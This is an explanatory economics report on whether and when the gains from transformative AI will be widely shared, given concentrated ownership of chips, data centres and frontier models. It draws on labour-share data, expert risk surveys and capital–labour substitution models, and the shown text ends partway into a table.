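# How Long It Might Take to Share the Gains from AI When Few Own the Compute and the Media

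## What it means for the gains from AI to be shared, and how to measure the wait

Artificial intelligence could make a society much richer while most of its members still wait for their share. Earlier technologies opened similar gaps, but AI adds the concern that a small group of companies and investors may own the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run the models), the models themselves and many of the channels that bring people their news. These owners could then influence both where the money goes and what the public hears about it. How long the wait might last depends first on what counts as the gains being shared.

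A hypothetical country has five equal-sized households with yearly incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $130,000. Total income is $300,000, and the median household, the one in the middle, gets $50,000. The first four live on wages, while the fifth earns $10,000 from work and $120,000 from property. Then AI doubles output at unchanged prices, and the whole increase goes to the fifth household as profit. Output per person has doubled and no household's income has fallen, but the median household still gets $50,000.

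### Shares, real wages and the Gini coefficient

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of property. Wages in the five-household country total $180,000 both before and after income doubles, so the labour share falls from 60% to 30% and the capital share rises from 40% to 70%. Nobody's pay was cut, so a record-low labour share does not necessarily mean that wages have fallen.

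The real wage is the amount a wage can buy. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits in US businesses outside farming rose 4.2%, but only 0.7% after adjusting for higher prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A worker whose weekly pay rose from $1,000 to $1,042 could buy about what $1,007 had bought a year earlier.

A simple sum connects the two measures. In econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, an economics newsletter, the change in labour's share equals the growth of pay, minus inflation, minus the growth of productivity. Output per hour rose 2.4% over the same year, so real pay growth of 0.7% implies a fall of about 1.7% in labour's share. The match with the official series is only rough, since consumer prices differ from the prices of what businesses sell, but FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*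 (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's database, had a fall of 1.6% in its early November figures. (That is 1.6 percent of the share, or a little under one percentage point.)

Real wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, and in some models AI causes both. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers labour's share whenever firms can substitute AI for workers easily enough, but whether wages rise or fall depends on a separate threshold. With the paper's baseline numbers, 10% more AI capital lowers labour's share by about 1% but raises the real wage.

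Neither measure shows how income is divided among households. Economists often measure this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. It is the average gap between the incomes of two households drawn at random (the same household can be drawn twice), divided by twice the mean income. In the five-household country it rises from 0.35 to 0.57. Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, reports in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the top fifth of US households had 52% of income in 2024 and the bottom fifth had 3%. Those two shares alone imply an income Gini of at least 0.39. The speech's figures for wealth (under 3% for the bottom half, 59% for the top tenth, 15% for the top thousandth) imply a wealth Gini of at least 0.68.

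Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the strongest version, it can do all paid work. It would stand out largely for its speed. US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate it doubles in about 32 years, while at 10% a year it would double in a little over seven.

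### Five events under one name

"Sharing the gains" can refer to at least five events: people use AI, pay less for things, earn more, own part of the assets, or have a say in the rules. Any of these can happen decades before or after the others.

Widespread use of AI is probably the easiest form of sharing to achieve, but even use is uneven. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less. Barr also describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals did writing and analysis tasks with and without AI. With AI, they took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality, and the people who had done worst without it improved most. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens to pay. An employer with such staff might pay them more, hire fewer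 of them, cut prices, or keep the difference.

If competition forces prices down, households gain even if their pay stays the same. Barr's hopeful scenario, in which AI is a cheap commodity that everyone can get, is an example. If prices in the five-household country had fallen by a fifth, the median household's $50,000 would have bought what $62,500 bought before. Households can also gain through ownership, but someone who uses an AI assistant all day and owns no shares receives no dividends. As Barr points out, owners can reinvest their returns, so people who already hold assets tend to pull further ahead of those who live on wages.

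A say in the rules matters because tax law, competition law and public spending can change all the other forms of sharing. It can come before or after wage gains. British wages began to rise in line with productivity after the middle of the nineteenth century, when most working men could not yet vote. In many leading economies since the late twentieth century, real wages have stayed flat as productivity grew, despite universal suffrage, according to *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025). Given the same facts, a forecaster who defines sharing as use could reasonably say it has begun, while one who defines it as ownership could say it may never come.

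### Start, end and population

The delay is the number of years between AI clearly raising output per person and most people's incomes rising in step with it. The choice of start and end dates can change the result by decades, as steam power shows. Steam engines reached British industry in the late eighteenth century. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains to the economy came only after 1830, because the sectors that first used steam were so small. Another historian, Robert Allen, says wages caught up with productivity growth after mid-century, at the end of the period economists call Engels' pause. The wait was therefore sixty years or more from the arrival of the engines, but about twenty from the start of the economic gains.

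The length of the wait depends as much on which population is counted as on which dates are chosen. In mid-century Manchester, just before the national catch-up began, mechanical weaving was ruining the hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing wages. Measured for that trade alone, the wait never ended in shared gains. For AI, the main choice is whether to measure the wait for one country or for the world. A government with AI companies on its territory can tax them and pay its citizens from the proceeds, so the wait could end in that country while continuing everywhere else.

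Measuring the wait in years can also mislead, because a household whose income stands still falls further behind when the economy grows faster. Over twenty years, the economy around it becomes about one and a half times as rich if output grows by 2.2% a year, and nearly seven times as rich if output grows by 10%.

Recovering a lost position is different from sharing in new gains. Suppose AI cuts someone's wage by a fifth, and ten years later the wage is back where it was. That person has recovered but has had no part of the growth in between. Workers can also get a good part of the gains without regaining their old share of output. If output doubles and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, total wages still rise by half.

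How long recovery takes depends heavily on which earlier level of the labour share is the target. The US labour share in nonfarm business was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* starts from 63.9% in early 2000, and Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, compares decade averages. The last column below assumes that the share rises as fast as it has fallen since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year. Nobody forecasts this, and the calculation only shows how the choice of baseline affects the wait.

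| Level to recover | Labour share | Gap in points | Years to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2020 (Scheid) | 55.5% | 2.8 | 7 |
| Average of the 1990s (Scheid) | 61.7% | 9.0 | 21 |
| Average of the 1980s (Scheid) | 62.4% | 9.7 | 23 |
| First quarter of 2000 (Popular Information) | 63.9% | 11.2 | 27 |
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (Phillips) | 66.2% | 13.5 | 32 |

### The position in late 2026

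Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government. The 52.7% for nonfarm business differs because it covers a narrower sector and makes an allowance for the work of the self-employed. The nonfarm business share is at its lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth some $330 billion a year.

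None of this shows that AI caused the fall. The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause, because on Phillips's chart the share fell long before anyone could use ChatGPT and has been between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing to cheaper countries as older explanations, and automation and possibly AI as more recent ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) blames slow wage growth on policies that strengthened employers and treats technology as little more than a distraction.

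Sources disagree about labour's share over the last few years. In June 2026, Scheid attributed the latest decline at least partly to AI adoption. About nine weeks later, the headline of *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) put the share at a record low before the AI boom had begun. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, denies that there has been any recent decline. Customs duties have surged, and businesses pay almost all of them. The duties count towards the value of output but go to the government, so they lower labour's measured share without adding to profits. Correcting for this, Prakken finds no fall in the more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

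That correction matters, but it probably doesn't account for everything. By the Bureau's figures, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, and a tax alone would not cause that rise.

Evidence from the job market is inconclusive. Job postings have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet finding that this trend began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and better fits the rise in interest rates. In November, Barr still saw "relatively little displacement" of workers.

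It is not obvious that the wait has begun. US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, hardly more than its average since 1947. Growth was much stronger in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. One quarter is thin evidence, but if that pace holds, historians may well date the start of the wait to about now.

### How experts rank the concentration of power

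Income shares measure only what has happened so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead with a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. It covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

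"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and an 11% chance with pragmatic countermeasures. When the whole panel picked their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose this one, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

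The 18% covers more than the chance that a few people end up with everything. A loss of $100 billion, a million deaths, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy would each have counted as catastrophic. The category also combines who holds power with who receives the benefits, though these may be different people. The panelists were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters. Some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that opinion was especially divided on power centralization because it has no historical base rate.

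The panel agreed more on who would bear the harm. It judged AI users extremely vulnerable to the centralization of power. Across most of the 24 risks, it considered the companies that supply compute and data the least vulnerable.

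## Who owns the compute, the models and the companies

The expert panel thought compute suppliers were least at risk from a concentration of power. One Taiwanese firm makes most of the advanced chips, and five American firms own most of the computing power built from them. Ownership of models is less concentrated, because free models trail the best by only a few months. Most of the companies that own the compute are publicly traded, but a small part of the population holds nearly all their shares.

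### Chips

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but have no factories, so they use foundries, which make chips for other firms. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had a record 72.5% of the global foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the market researcher TrendForce.

That figure covers chips of all kinds, including those in phones, and it understates TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the parts that go into the chips of four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that TSMC makes the processors and joins them to their memory. The fast memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The four designers took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, and the memory shortage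 will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A newcomer therefore needs a place in the queue for supply as well as money. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power.

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), but has about 90% of the market for AI chips, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) from the Chinese news agency 财联社. The gap probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. These add to the world's computing power, but outsiders could hardly buy them until recently.

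Nvidia's profit margin is 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, so it can't have faced much price competition yet, but that could change. 财联社 reports that AMD more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter, and that Google and Amazon now sell their chips to other companies. About 150 firms are developing AI chips of some kind, though any that want the most advanced manufacturing will probably have to wait for capacity at TSMC too.

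### Data centres

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the finished chips, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It estimates that the hyperscalers, the five companies with the largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

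These are estimates, since no company publishes a full inventory. The researchers start from the revenue that chip sellers report, then divide the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. They repeat the calculation with many plausible inputs and report the middle result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that it uses "owner" loosely, since outside investors own part of some data centres and others serve as security for loans. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 in 2024 alone, but China would need millions to come close to the American total.

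The location of compute also matters, because governments can most easily tax what is in their own territory. The United States has received 72% of all AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, where most people live. China's share is higher here than in the ownership figures partly because this count assigns chips to the country that receives them, regardless of who owns them.

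The companies that develop the best-known models own little of this compute. The table shows how much compute each developer used in December 2025, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and lists the main owners of the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
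| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Epoch AI estimates that these five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest serves the cloud companies' other customers. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the posts, search results and advertisements that people see, so some of the same hardware affects what the public hears about AI.

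The labs' share is growing fast. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports his reasoning that the two labs will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity could provide more compute than everything built before. This is possible, but it requires the labs' revenue to keep growing about as fast as their bills. The labs would also often be renting the compute they control, so its owners would still be paid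 for it.

### The cost of entry

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Bloomberg compiled the total, which includes some items unrelated to AI. It also includes leases of up to 30 years and energy contracts, so the companies will not spend it all soon.

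Their spending plans for 2026 alone better indicate what a competitor would need. Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The build-out is also visible in the national accounts, where US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, about double its average from 2009 to 2024, according to Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026).

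The supply of chips limits companies already at the frontier more tightly than money does. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as its main evidence that money is not the immediate obstacle for these companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the build-out and warns that rising prices could shut out researchers and scientists. Scarce chips tend to go to buyers who can reserve them years ahead, mostly the companies that already own the compute. This may be why the hyperscalers' share of compute rose even as more companies tried to enter.

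### Frontier models

Models are harder to count than chips, because a company can copy a model at almost no cost. One way to judge concentration is to count the developers near the top. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1. Anthropic's main line of models therefore went from clearly behind to ahead with one release, which is a good sign of rivalry.

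Rival AI companies are less independent than they look. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, whose own models compete with Anthropic's, so Google earns money whichever of the two a customer chooses. This competition can still lower prices for users, but ownership stays with a handful of companies.

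### The owners of the owners

All five hyperscalers, Nvidia and TSMC are publicly traded, so hundreds of millions of people could own shares in them, but shareholding is even more unequal than wealth as a whole. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the Gini coefficient of publicly traded stock in the United States at well over 0.9. The Gini would be exactly 0.9 if one tenth of the population owned all the stock in equal parts. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. The poorest half of the population has about half of its wealth in property, typically people's own homes, which gives them no claim on these companies' profits.

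Pension funds spread ownership more widely than a list of private shareholders suggests. They pool the savings of many workers and usually invest part of the money in a broad range of listed companies. How much the workers gain depends on the type of pension. In a personal retirement account, the saver owns the investments, so any Nvidia shares in the account add to the saver's wealth when their price rises. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so if the shares do well, the main effect may be that the employer pays less into the fund. Either way, people with low or irregular wages tend to save little for retirement, and those without paid work save least.

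Savers also have little say in how the companies are run. Fund managers usually cast the votes that come with shares held by pension and index funds. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes, which let them keep control even though other people own most of the stock.

Private companies, which don't trade on the stock market, are a further difficulty. They held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in its technology and know-how. Outsiders find these hard to price, and publishing the details can destroy their value. Large investors can pay experts to examine the firm in private, so they will offer more for a share than small investors would.

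The timing of a listing determines who gets the early growth. Suppose a company grows from $1 billion to $500 billion in private hands, then lists and doubles in value. Ignoring dilution from new shares, an investor who put in $1,000 at the start has $1 million, while someone who bought $1,000 of stock on the first day of trading has $2,000. The public has some indirect access before a listing, because listed companies own parts of private ones. Microsoft shareholders, for example, have had a small interest in OpenAI.

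The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic is now heading for its own listing. Index funds and pension funds could then buy shares. The move is also mild evidence against the expectation that AI companies will stay private indefinitely. A lab's know-how may be a reason to stay private, but a compute bill approaching $40 billion a year is a strong reason to raise money on public markets. Trammell thinks the incentive to go public would fade if wealth became extremely concentrated, since a company would gain little by selling shares to savers who had almost nothing to invest.

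Listing a company on the stock market does not give shares to people who can't afford them. Giving them a stake would take a policy such as a public fund that holds shares for every citizen.

### Open-weight models

Open weights are probably the strongest force against concentration. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, and on December 1 Amazon released Ergo.

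*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The gap has shown no clear trend in more than two years, even though closed models have improved greatly.

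Other measurements give similar or slightly longer lags. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. All of these measurements compare public releases, so they leave out any unreleased models the leading labs are using internally.

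A lag of several months is short compared with the decades that wages took to catch up in industrial Britain. If the lag stays this short, people outside the leading labs will not have to wait long for the *capability*. But it could grow, because developers can stop publishing model weights at any time and governments can restrict their release. Even a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

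Open models already put pressure on prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do, at a fraction of the cost, many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. Some investors fear that models will become a commodity and the labs' profits will disappear. On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

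The hardware is also becoming more productive. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

### Running a free model

Running a large model costs money even though downloading it is free. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so one copy of Ergo needs at least four. 财联社 puts the price of a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000, so four would cost about $120,000, before the rest of the server, the electricity or any extra memory the model needs while running. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. A university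 or a medium-sized firm could afford this, and since one copy can serve many people at once, the cost per person could be quite low. Few households could buy such a machine.

Competing with the leading companies costs much more. If Anthropic gave a rival all its weights for free, the rival would save the cost of developing the model but would still need the computers to serve Anthropic's customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products. If Anthropic's split is similar, the rival would pay around $20 billion a year for computing.

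Most users of open models will rent access from specialist companies such as Fireworks, which run the models on their own or rented chips and charge by the amount of text processed. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Competition among these companies should keep the price of using an open model close to the cost of running it, but much of that cost is for chips. If models become cheap and chips stay scarce, a good part of the profit may move from the labs to the owners of data centres and their suppliers.

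If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the total, the world had roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, or one for every 400 people. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, there would be one H100-equivalent for every person by about the end of 2030. The shortages of memory and advanced chips make growth for that long doubtful. Even if it continued, the same five companies would still hold about 70% of the total unless ownership also spread.

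## How ownership of AI could take a growing part of income

Concentrated ownership has little effect on incomes if the thing owned earns little. Two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects inequality because Americans spend little on carrots. Capital means everything besides labour that people use to produce things, including machines, buildings, software and chips. It has usually earned 20% to 40% of national income in rich countries. If AI pushes that share towards 100%, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital.

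In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely discussed argument that AI will give the owners of capital a growing share of income. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because workers gained when owners accumulated capital. They think he is probably right about the future, because full automation would end those gains. A small group would then hold most of the capital, and the largest fortunes would keep growing fastest.

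### Why accumulation used to raise wages

A carpenter gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. As owners accumulate hammers, they earn less on each one, and the people who can use them become more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell, but the price will be so low that their total income falls and everyone else gains.

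Capital and labour are gross complements if more capital per worker lowers capital's share of income, as in the desert, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms respond to relative prices, determines which they are. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. The economist Devesh Raval explains that Piketty's prediction of a rising capital share requires an elasticity above 1.

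Most of the evidence points to a lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Hassett, in *Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century*, gives about 0.6 as the typical estimate. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for low substitutability in the United States. They add that among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares of income.

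As evidence for the opposite view, Piketty notes that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had relatively little capital. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually tightly at the time. They also cite a reanalysis in which the anomaly disappears after corrections for housing, depreciation and the prices of capital goods. Their account of the past looks sound. The recent fall in labour's share of income in the United States does not refute it, because new technology or weaker unions can lower that share even while capital accumulation raises it.

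### A worked example

Economists often describe the relationship with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$Y = \left[a K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a) L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is the weight of capital in production and σ is the elasticity. If firms pay for each input according to what it adds to output, the two incomes have this ratio:

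$$\frac{\text{income of capital}}{\text{income of labour}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Suppose capital's share starts at 35%, so the ratio is 35 to 65, or 0.54. Capital per worker then quadruples. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a quarter of its starting value and capital's share drops to 12%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio doubles and capital's share rises to 52%. The table gives the other results, with every starting value except capital's share set to 100.

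| | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 12% | 52% |
| Output per worker | 100 | 136 | 182 |
| Wage | 100 | 184 | 135 |
| Total income of capital owners | 100 | 46 | 270 |
| Income per unit of capital | 100 | 11 | 68 |

Wages rise in both cases. With the lower elasticity, workers gain so much that the owners end up with less than half their former income, even though they own four times as much capital.

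With an elasticity of 2, capital per worker has to grow about 279-fold for capital's share of income to reach 90%. That takes about 56 years at 10% annual growth, compounded continuously, and about 19 years at 30%. By then output per worker has grown 42-fold and the wage 6.5-fold.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that capital keeps growing at those rates and that more capital never lowers pay. It therefore leaves out the most direct threat to wages, which is that machines can lower pay by taking over people's jobs.

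### When machines can do every job

Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above 1 once machines can do all kinds of work. Robots would then stay useful as their number grew, even without more workers, and the share of income paid to their owners would rise towards 100%.

This would be new, because even highly automated industries rely on people somewhere in the supply chain. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics, counted across the whole chain, has stayed at about 50%.

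Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages. For dates, they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers and give no estimate of their own. The survey's median estimate for machines that can do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress, so both dates are probably too late.

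Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that demand for human work would disappear. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Food became cheap, and people moved into jobs nobody could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep wanting things like company, art and podcasts from other people because a person provides them.

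Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector in *What will be scarce?*. It could include more than singers and dancers. For example, software might take over a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls while patients still paid to hear a diagnosis from a person.

Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described one of his team's experiments to Patel. People offered real money for an art print that they believed either a person or an AI had made. When only one copy existed, they offered much more for the human print. With 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. This is good evidence that people will pay extra for human work, but the extra may be much smaller for anything people produce in large numbers.

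In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that the argument from robots outnumbering workers is too quick, because some goods by their nature include a human performer. Trammell also imagines a Mongolian economist several centuries ago, who might have predicted that machines would give everyone enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and that people would then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new machine-made things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to happen again but says it could go either way.

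The history of computing supports both sides. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling because the price of each transistor fell even faster. More recently, the price of computing has risen. An H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better, because it can now be used for more valuable AI work. So labour's share probably depends on whether people tire of machine-made goods faster than new ones appear. Imas says economists lack the data to tell, since nobody has systematically measured what people would pay to keep a human involved.

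Some jobs might survive for other reasons. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* points out that somebody has to be legally responsible for what an AI does, and that workers can lobby governments to protect their jobs. Trammell considers such barriers temporary, because organisations and political systems that run on AI would outcompete those that don't. Even temporary protection could matter a lot to mid-career workers.

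### How far labour's share could fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. For that to happen, machines would have to become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital grows only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Savers might want 3% to 5% a year. AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better chips make it obsolete, so it would have to earn about 33%. If the return drops below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with its share of income at 70% or 80%.

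The worked example shows how soon this could happen. Suppose capital in the example earns 12% a year at the start, and its owners need 8%, with 5% to replace worn-out equipment and 3% to compensate them for waiting. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls to 8% when capital per worker has grown about 4.2-fold. Capital's share then stops rising at 52.5%, short of 90%. For the share to rise further, the machines would have to keep improving.

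Trammell and Patel expect that. They argue that if labour no longer limits production, each advance in technology could permanently speed up growth, because machines would build more machines faster. Albrecht replies that faster progress also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. In the June interview, Trammell acknowledged that robots might multiply quickly while their price fell even faster, which would shrink their total value.

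The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht misses the point by asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. The criticism is fair if machines do every job for less than a person needs to live on. But Albrecht's reasoning applies to the years before that, which may matter most to people now waiting for a share of the gains.

### Three degrees of automation

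Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, add a distinction that the basic CES example lacks. They separate physical capital, which includes computers and robots, from the AI software that runs on it:

$$Y = F\big(K,\; G(H, AI)\big)$$

The function *G* combines human thinking, *H*, and the work of the software, *AI*, into the total supply of thinking. *F* combines that supply with physical capital. Machines and instructions are useless without each other, so the elasticity of substitution between them stays below 1. AI can change only the elasticity inside *G*, between human and artificial thinking.

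If AI remains a tool that needs a human user, this inner elasticity is also below 1. AI grows abundant while human thinking stays scarce, so the income goes to people. In the middle scenario, AI does some essential tasks alone but others still need a person. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which eventually limit production and therefore pay well. In the last scenario, AI can do every essential task, so people are no longer needed and hardware becomes the scarce input.

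| Scenario | Physical capital's share | Human work's share | AI software's share | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
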